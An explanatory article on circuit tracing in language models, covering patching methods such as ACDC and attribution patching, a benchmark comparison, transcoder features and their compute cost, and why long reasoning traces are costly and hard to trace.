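# Circuit tracing in language models and its cost on long reasoning traces

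## What a circuit is and what a reasoning trace adds

Circuit tracing identifies which internal parts of a neural network produced a given output and how those parts interacted. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of networks as well as their behaviour. A group at OpenAI introduced the vocabulary in 2020 while studying image classifiers, and researchers began applying it to language models the following year. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the basic reason for this work is that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

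The best-known results concern a short prompt and a single word of output. But current language models often write thousands of words of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace changes what there is to explain and how much work explaining it takes.

### The parts of a language model

For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued it with "Austin".

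Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The Dallas sentence has about ten. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the starting value of a vector that the model updates at that position. This vector is called the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), and each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" gets the highest score. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token.

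*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them. It therefore makes sense to speak of a link between units many layers apart.

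Each layer has two parts. The MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately, using hidden units called neurons. At the position of "Dallas", MLP neurons might add the information that Dallas is in Texas. But the model has to produce its answer at "is", and an MLP cannot move anything from one position to another. Attention heads do that. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the output of a head at position $i$ is

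$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head computes these shares from the products $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK part) therefore settle where the information comes from, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ (the OV part) settle what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models of at most two layers that had attention heads and no MLPs. They left the MLPs out partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and that difficulty shaped most of what came later.

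### Two meanings of "circuit"

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, often just one neuron. They expect each feature to respond to a recognisable property of the input. Two features share an edge if they are in adjacent layers, and the strength of the edge is the weight learned in training.

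The researchers mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a crude early curve detector to a better one in a later layer. These weights are positive along the shape of a curve and slightly negative or zero around it, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector. The researchers then set weights by hand to follow this pattern and obtained units that behaved much like the trained ones. They considered claims about circuits falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

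Work on language models has loosened the definition. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) represents a model as a graph, with its internal objects as nodes and the signals between them as edges. An edge belongs to the circuit if interfering with its signal worsens a chosen measure of performance. The circuit is faithful if the model still gives the target output when only the circuit's edges are working. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise defines a circuit as a part of the graph that can reproduce the model's input-output behaviour on its own. Every model has at least a trivial circuit in that sense, so finding one is an achievement only if it is small.

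Edges can also come from attribution, which is a calculation of how much one unit contributed to another on a particular prompt. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is a connection strength and $a_s$ is how active the source was. Suppose a model has a feature for Texas with a strong connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". On the Dallas prompt the edge is large. If the prompt mentions Oakland instead and the Texas feature stays silent, $a_s$ is zero and the edge disappears, although nobody has touched the model. (Even $w$ depends partly on the prompt, since it includes the attention shares the model used there.)

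These definitions support different claims. InceptionV1 has the same weights for every image, so a weight's presence does not show that it mattered for a particular image. An attribution edge describes one prompt and may not hold for another. An edge found by interfering with the model depends on the task, the performance measure and what the researcher substituted for the original signal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that return one circuit for a whole task from attribution graphs, which researchers build separately for each prompt. Two groups could therefore list different parts in the circuit for naming state capitals and both be correct.

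Ameisen and colleagues apply attribution to a replacement model, a copy of the original in which trained components called transcoders replace the MLPs. They warn that the copy may produce the same output through different mechanisms. An attribution graph of the copy is therefore a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there.

### Polysemantic neurons and the search for features

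On any of these definitions, a circuit is readable only if its nodes mean something. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons also make the edges hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

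Language models seem to be worse than image classifiers in this respect. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. Some of that failure may be due to GPT-4 or to the explanations having to be short, but the result still suggests that reading a circuit neuron by neuron would be difficult.

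The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In an early example from InceptionV1, one layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such unit, and the car information is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. A layer can hold these extra features because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Using these directions causes interference, because activity along one looks like faint activity along others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, they are seldom active at the same time and interfere little.

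Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. It had to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and then recover the original as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They gave it 20 features of unequal importance and 5 dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser it stored more than five, at first by putting them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU step the network never did this. The experiment proves that training can produce superposition. How far the result carries over to full-sized models the researchers themselves called very unclear, though there is reason to expect pressure in that direction.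 An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model a hundred times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output.

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. Neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition, if a layer had enough neurons for all its features but still stored them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

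In either case neurons are the wrong parts to list, so researchers went looking for features. They wanted a procedure that splits a layer's tangled activity into many directions, few of them active at once, each with a meaning a person can name. Transcoders are one product of that search. The case against neurons is not settled, and Ameisen and colleagues grant that tracing with MLP neurons can still give useful insights. Researchers also haven't agreed on what a feature is. The toy-model researchers weighed three working definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as anything a sufficiently large model would represent with its own neuron. Three years later, Lindsey and colleagues still called the notion fuzzy.

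### Steps inside a forward pass and steps in writing

Completing the Dallas sentence takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the model writes down neither. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) had looked for such unwritten steps with prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where a model would first have to identify Stevie Wonder. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found Texas features active on the way to the answer, alongside a shortcut that bypassed them. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had identified on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and did so within a single forward pass.

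The number of layers limits how many steps of this kind can follow one another, since each needs the result of the one before and the pass ends at the top of the stack. Writing removes the limit. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure in one line:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The model $M$ takes the text so far, $S_k$, and produces one token, which is added to the end of the text before the model runs again. A result that took all the layers to compute thus re-enters the first layer as an ordinary embedding, and every layer can process it further. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) distinguishes two benefits: written steps serve as an external memory, and each extra token gives the model another forward pass, whatever the token is. In some experiments, strings of dots have provided part of the benefit of readable reasoning.

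When the model computes a later token, it can use the words it has already written. If it has written "Texas", every subsequent pass has that word as input. It can also use internal states, because attention heads take input from the residual stream at earlier positions. That stream contains whatever the layers computed there, including information that never appeared in the text. In practice, software stores the relevant vectors in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

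A rhyming couplet shows the difference. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Tracing back from that last word, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Interfering with them there changed the final word, while the same interference at other positions had no effect. A line break as such tells a reader nothing about rabbits. (They found planned words of this kind in only about half the poems they examined.)

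Levy and colleagues hold that the tokens are the only carrier of information from one pass to the next. This is correct in the sense that the cache contains nothing the model could not recompute from the text. If the same words are run through the same model, the plan for "rabbit" reappears on the line break. But someone tracing causes needs to follow the route the information took, which here ran through an internal state. Such routes only run from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 20 can use what the first 19 layers computed at an earlier position, but the output of the top layer can reach the bottom layer at a later position only as a written token. Any chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers must therefore pass through the text.

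### Why anyone would trace a trace, and how long traces are

Although the trace is in English, reading it is not enough to learn how the model reached its answer, because the text may not reflect the computation that produced it. Whether it does is called trace faithfulness. Levy and colleagues imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. That person would write down results without the working, perhaps in private abbreviations, and an onlooker could easily misread the board. They make the same point with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). A program needs the earlier entries to compute 42, but those entries do not reveal its method. Another program could add 10 to every number it stores, subtract 10 whenever it reads one back, and work just as well.

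These examples show that the text a model writes may not match its computation. How often this happens in real models is an empirical question, and the people interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* disagreed. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would. Circuit tracing could help with this dispute because it draws its evidence from internal activity and does not assume that the text is faithful. However, Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Tracing also requires the weights, so outsiders mostly have to study models that anyone can download.

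The other obstacle is length. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to assess reasoning text, reports average trace lengths from 503 tokens for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens (124 sentences) in one experiment and 3,903 (197 sentences) in another. Models write far more on harder problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave models 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. Average output per attempt ranged from 22,200 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.6 Sol Max at 37,100. These totals include the final answer, but that was only a Python function, so most of the output was presumably reasoning.

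Failed attempts were longer than successful ones for every model with a reported comparison. GLM 5.1 averaged 18,200 tokens when it was right and 62,100 when it was wrong, so the traces that most need explaining also tend to be the longest. An output of 37,100 tokens is about 3,700 times as long as the Dallas prompt, and the model ran a separate forward pass for each token.

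## Finding a circuit by patching model components

Researchers developed their methods for finding circuits in language models on single sentences with one word left for the model to fill in. Their main tool was activation patching, in which they ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measured how much the output changed. Because patching is done on the model itself rather than on a replacement model, a large effect is direct evidence that the component mattered. However, every component needs its own run, and most later methods try to get the same information from fewer runs.

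### From a behaviour to a list of components

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the early circuit studies followed much the same routine. Researchers picked a narrow behaviour that the model showed reliably, wrote prompts that brought it out, and chose a metric for it. They decided what counted as a component, such as an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron. Then they patched components one at a time, dropped those that made little difference, and repeated the process with slightly different prompts until they were satisfied.

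*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the classic case, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Each prompt has a partner with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, so that no name is clearly right. An activation from the partner still carries the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but no information about which name appeared twice in the original prompt.

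Their metric was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, so here

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

GPT-2 small's logit difference $m$ averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent, because many other words could follow. The logit difference compares only the two names. The effect of patching a component is the change in $m$ when its activation $a$ on the original prompt is replaced with its activation $a'$ on the partner prompt.

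Researchers can also substitute zero or the component's average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual level of activity, so they used averages to knock heads out. Conmy and colleagues preferred values from a real second prompt, since zeros and averages may put the model in states it never otherwise reaches. The choice of second prompt also determines which task the experiment tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a second prompt that replaces a name with a random one. The patch then tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

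### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. A large effect therefore leaves open whether the head acted on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test a single connection, from a head $h$ to a receiver $R$:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt with $h$'s output taken from the partner, while holding every other head at its original output. The change can now travel only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Record what arrives at $R$.
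3. Run the original prompt once more, give $R$ the altered input, and let everything after $R$ compute as usual. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the edge.

The receiver can be the final logits or one input to an attention head, such as its query. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any number of paths.

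### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Among the heads connected directly to the logits, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) mattered most for the right answer. At the final word, "to", these Name Mover Heads put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through a head's OV matrix and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

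To find out why the model answers "Mary" and not "John", the researchers used path patching on the Name Movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching these heads made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so the heads must normally suppress that attention. The researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). They work at the final word and attend mostly to the second "John". They pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Further experiments separated the two and showed that the position had the greater effect.

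Tracing one more step back led to heads that work at the second "John". Some, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend to the first "John". Others, the Induction Heads, attend to the word after it, "went". Induction Heads were already known to continue repeated patterns by promoting B after A B ... A. They depend on Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it.

The circuit first detects, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-Inhibition Heads then carry that location to the final word and direct the Name Movers' attention away from it. The Name Movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

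Two findings complicated this account. First, heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer, and patching them raised the logit difference. The researchers speculated that such heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Second, knocking out all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Movers to the circuit. This is a serious problem for patching in general, since a component can look unimportant merely because others can take over its role.

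The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads knocked out, it kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so a high score does not show that a circuit is complete. A search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The researchers also did not explain the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without those after the first layer.

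Better evidence came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. In sentences with an extra "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding an extra "John" instead did not increase the error rate.

### ACDC

Finding this circuit took a great deal of human judgement. The year after, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the complete graph $G$ of the model and prunes a copy of it, $H$:

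1. Run the partner prompts and store the activation on every edge.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge $e$ entering a node, replace what it carries with the stored value and run the model.
4. Delete the edge permanently if $D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise restore it.

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they agree. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. Deleted edges stay deleted, so each test runs on a model without the edges removed earlier, and the order of testing can change the result.

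GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. ACDC tests each edge once, so a run needs up to about 32,900 forward passes, each of which can process a batch of prompts. One run with 50 sentences took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using a coarser graph that did not split the heads. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

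ACDC's clearest success was on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the indirect-object task, ACDC recovered nine heads, all from the 26 in the manual circuit, but missed the negative heads. With a much lower threshold it found them, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, in a graph of 443 edges. There is no obvious way to tell which threshold is right. Comparing the results with a manual circuit doesn't show this either, because, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, people include unnecessary edges and overlook important ones.

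### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with calculus. Let $m(e)$ be the metric as a function of the activation $e$ on one edge, with everything else as in the original run. Exact patching measures $m(e') - m(e)$, where $e'$ is the partner's value. A first-order Taylor expansion around the original value gives

$$m(e') - m(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial e}$$

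One forward pass on the original prompt gives $e$ for every edge, one on the partner gives every $e'$, and a single backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients. Scoring an edge from $u$ to $v$ then only requires multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. All edges into $v$ share that gradient because $v$'s input is a sum of earlier outputs. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the idea to edges, ranked them by the size of their scores and kept the top $k$. They called this edge attribution patching (EAP).

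The approximation would be exact if the metric changed linearly between the two values, but it fails when the change is nonlinear. Suppose an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A small change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, yet swapping in the partner's query might move the attention to a different token. Attribution patching then misses an important component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure that produce such false negatives and proposed a corrected version.

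The estimates can also be too large. On a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched exact patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice the true effects. The method fails if the metric is the KL divergence from the original output, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero in the original run, so every gradient is zero. The accuracy of the approximation may also depend on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two robot-control models and found that the approximation tracked exact patching closely in only one.

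A common remedy is to measure the slope at several points between the two values and take the average, a technique called integrated gradients:

$$m(e') - m(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial m}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e + \frac{z}{Z}(e' - e)}$$

One variant, EAP-IG-inputs, moves only the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and lets the model compute the rest, so it needs about $Z$ extra forward passes and $Z$ extra backward passes. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations layer by layer and needs about $Z$ of each for every layer. Mueller and colleagues used $Z = 5$.

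The table gives the number of passes for one batch of prompt pairs. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes about 1.6 million edges when counted the same way as for GPT-2 small.

| Method | GPT-2 small (32,923 edges) | Llama-3.1 8B (about 1.6 million edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | about 32,900 forward | about 1.6 million forward |
| ACDC | up to 32,900 forward | up to 1.6 million forward |
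| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG-inputs | about 7 forward, 5 backward | about 7 forward, 5 backward |
| EAP-IG-activations | about 60 of each | about 160 of each |

Even if a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP is about 8,000 times cheaper than ACDC on GPT-2 small. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's passes grow exponentially with the number of nodes. But the published algorithm has one test per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.)

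Unexpectedly, EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though it needs less compute. Presumably, much of the error in EAP's individual scores doesn't change how the edges rank. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

### How the methods rank in a benchmark

These comparisons from 2022 and 2023 used small models and treated circuits found by people as the correct answer. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, instead measures how well the circuits work. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each method, the researchers build circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the edges, and compute each circuit's faithfulness,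 where 0 matches a model whose components have all been replaced and 1 matches the intact model. The CMD score is the average distance from 1 across sizes, so lower is better. The CPR score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model.

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. The benchmark did not include ACDC, and the most similar method it tested, exact edge patching, had mixed results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.02. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so the researchers had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands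 at once. The researchers excluded any method that needed more than a week, so they did not run exact patching on the larger models.

Later entries have improved on these scores, though not by much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with eight methods from three teams. The best CPR scores came from averaging the edge scores of four methods, which raised the result on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43, but that team submitted results for only the two smallest models. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD scores were mostly level with the best baselines, apart from one bad failure on Llama-3.1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear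 steps, was the best attribution method on MIB and used a single backward pass. Gradient methods have thus replaced one-at-a-time patching for the search, but exact patching remains useful for checking the few components they select.

### Why paired prompts fit reasoning poorly

All the benchmark's leading methods compare activations from two prompts, which makes sense only if the activations correspond. They do in the indirect-object sentences, where every name is a single token, so the second "John" and its replacement have the same position and the same role in the sentence.

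Many automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all positions in the prompt, then include the edge in the circuit at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this goes wrong. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a score near zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On the indirect-object task, letting positive and negative scores cancel changed 17 per cent of the top-ranked 1 per cent of edges, compared with 4 per cent when the researchers changed only the sample of sentences. On the task about years, scoring each position separately matched the faithfulness of the older circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Conmy and colleagues had already met the problem in the documentation task, where one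 head does different jobs at different positions, but they did not separate positions there because the prompts were long and the runs would have become much slower.

Finding a circuit that distinguishes token positions requires examples whose positions line up. To relax this requirement, Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, which they call a schema. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject, despite their different lengths. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels, but the same spans must still occur in the same order in every example.

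Reasoning traces rarely meet that condition. Suppose a researcher changes one number in a maths problem and has the model solve both versions. The traces may match for a sentence or two. Then, in one of them, the model takes an extra step, tries a different method or goes back to check a result, and the traces no longer line up. At token 300 the model may be multiplying in one trace and correcting a mistake in the other. Patching between them would change the topic, the grammar and the stage of the solution all at once, so the researcher would learn little about the effect of the number. A schema can't help if one trace contains a step that the other lacks.

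The metric can also be hard to define for a reasoning trace. A logit difference compares two competing tokens at a known position, but a researcher may want to know why the model abandoned an approach, and that decision has no single-token alternative.

Partner prompts are hard to write even for texts much shorter than a reasoning trace. For the science questions in MIB, Mueller and colleagues could not write partner prompts that differed in meaning, because the questions share no token-level template. They changed only the order of the answers or the symbols that label them. The partner prompt largely defines the task, so the circuits probably reflect how a model selects a letter more than how it answers a science question.

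Editing a single token in a written trace keeps the positions matched, but the rest of the text still follows from the old token, and the model might never have written it after the new one. Another approach is to use only one prompt. Arora and colleagues tried this on subject-verb agreement, measuring each activation's contribution relative to zero instead of its value on a second prompt, though their metric still compared two forms of the verb. Attribution graphs also need only one prompt. However, single-prompt scores include everything that supports the output, even the grammar and formatting that a well-matched second prompt would have cancelled out.

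## Choosing the units to trace

A researcher building an attribution graph for a prompt has to decide what its nodes will be. Attention heads and whole MLP layers, the usual units in patching studies, each do so many different things that a graph made of them explains little. The finer choices are the model's own MLP neurons and three kinds of learned feature, which come from sparse autoencoders, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. Neurons require no extra training and leave nothing out of the MLP's computation. Learned features require training a second network, sometimes much larger than the model under study, and that network reproduces the model only approximately. Researchers have accepted these drawbacks because they expected features to give smaller graphs that people could read. In 2026 several groups presented evidence that neurons might work as well.

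### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector $x$ at one place in the model and rewrites it as a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. A second matrix turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts both matrices so that the approximation is close while few features are active at once.

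An autoencoder describes what a vector contains but doesn't show how the model computed it. If a "Dallas" feature is active before an MLP layer and a "Texas" feature is active after it, the path between them runs through thousands of neurons, whose response to "Dallas" depends on what else is in the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder replaces the whole layer, so once the researcher holds the attention pattern constant, earlier features influence later ones through fixed weights.

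### The cross-layer transcoder and its price

In a per-layer transcoder, a feature at layer 5 contributes only to the output of layer 5's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it can contribute to the MLP outputs of layer 5 and every layer after it. The encoder computes the feature activations at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

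JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then estimates the MLP output $y^\ell$ by adding up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

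The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and $N$ is the number of features per layer. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. Multiplying by the length of the feature's decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder to compensate. The researcher sets $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, and $c$, which controls how soon tanh levels off.

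The decoder makes the CLT expensive. Features at layer 1 need a separate matrix for each of the $L$ layers, features at layer 2 need $L - 1$, and so on down to a single matrix at the last layer. That makes $L(L+1)/2$ matrices, compared with $L$ for a set of per-layer transcoders. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the decoder has

$$N d\, \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

parameters. With $N$ and $d$ fixed, doubling the depth of the model therefore makes the decoder about four times as large.

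Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take to train CLTs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on a billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU running at half its peak speed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimated 3,844 hours.

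The size of the decoder accounts for most of this. The smaller Gemma model has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so 2 million features need about 4.6 billion encoder parameters and 62 billion decoder parameters. The CLT would be more than 20 times as large as the model it explains. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training it takes about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, in line with the published estimate. The same arithmetic gives a rough price for the alternatives, assuming the same number of features and training tokens:

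| Unit | Trained parameters (Gemma 2 2B) | H100 hours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | none | none | nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder features | about 9 billion | about 30 | reconstruction error, and the step through the MLP |
| Per-layer transcoder features | about 9 billion | about 30 | reconstruction error |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | about 67 billion | about 210 | reconstruction error |

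The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion tokens. Scaling up their estimate for the larger Gemma model to account for the extra features and tokens alone gives 32 times the compute, or more than 120,000 H100 hours. Only a few features are active at any token, but their training code also did the multiplications for the inactive ones. They think that skipping these could reduce the compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Moving data between GPUs would then probably become the bottleneck, since a CLT needs $L$ times as much network bandwidth as a per-layer transcoder.

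Training is needed only once for each model, however many graphs researchers later build, but the number of active features affects the computation needed at every token of every trace. That number averaged 88 per token in the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model and 235 in the largest one for Haiku.

### What the extra parameters buy

The main benefit of the CLT is shorter paths through the graph. On an example prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The difference comes largely from features that repeat one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next layer. The CLT replaced this chain with features at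 layer 1 that write directly to all later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features, without starting at an error node. On another example prompt, it was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The graph completeness score, which gives partial credit for each step, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78.

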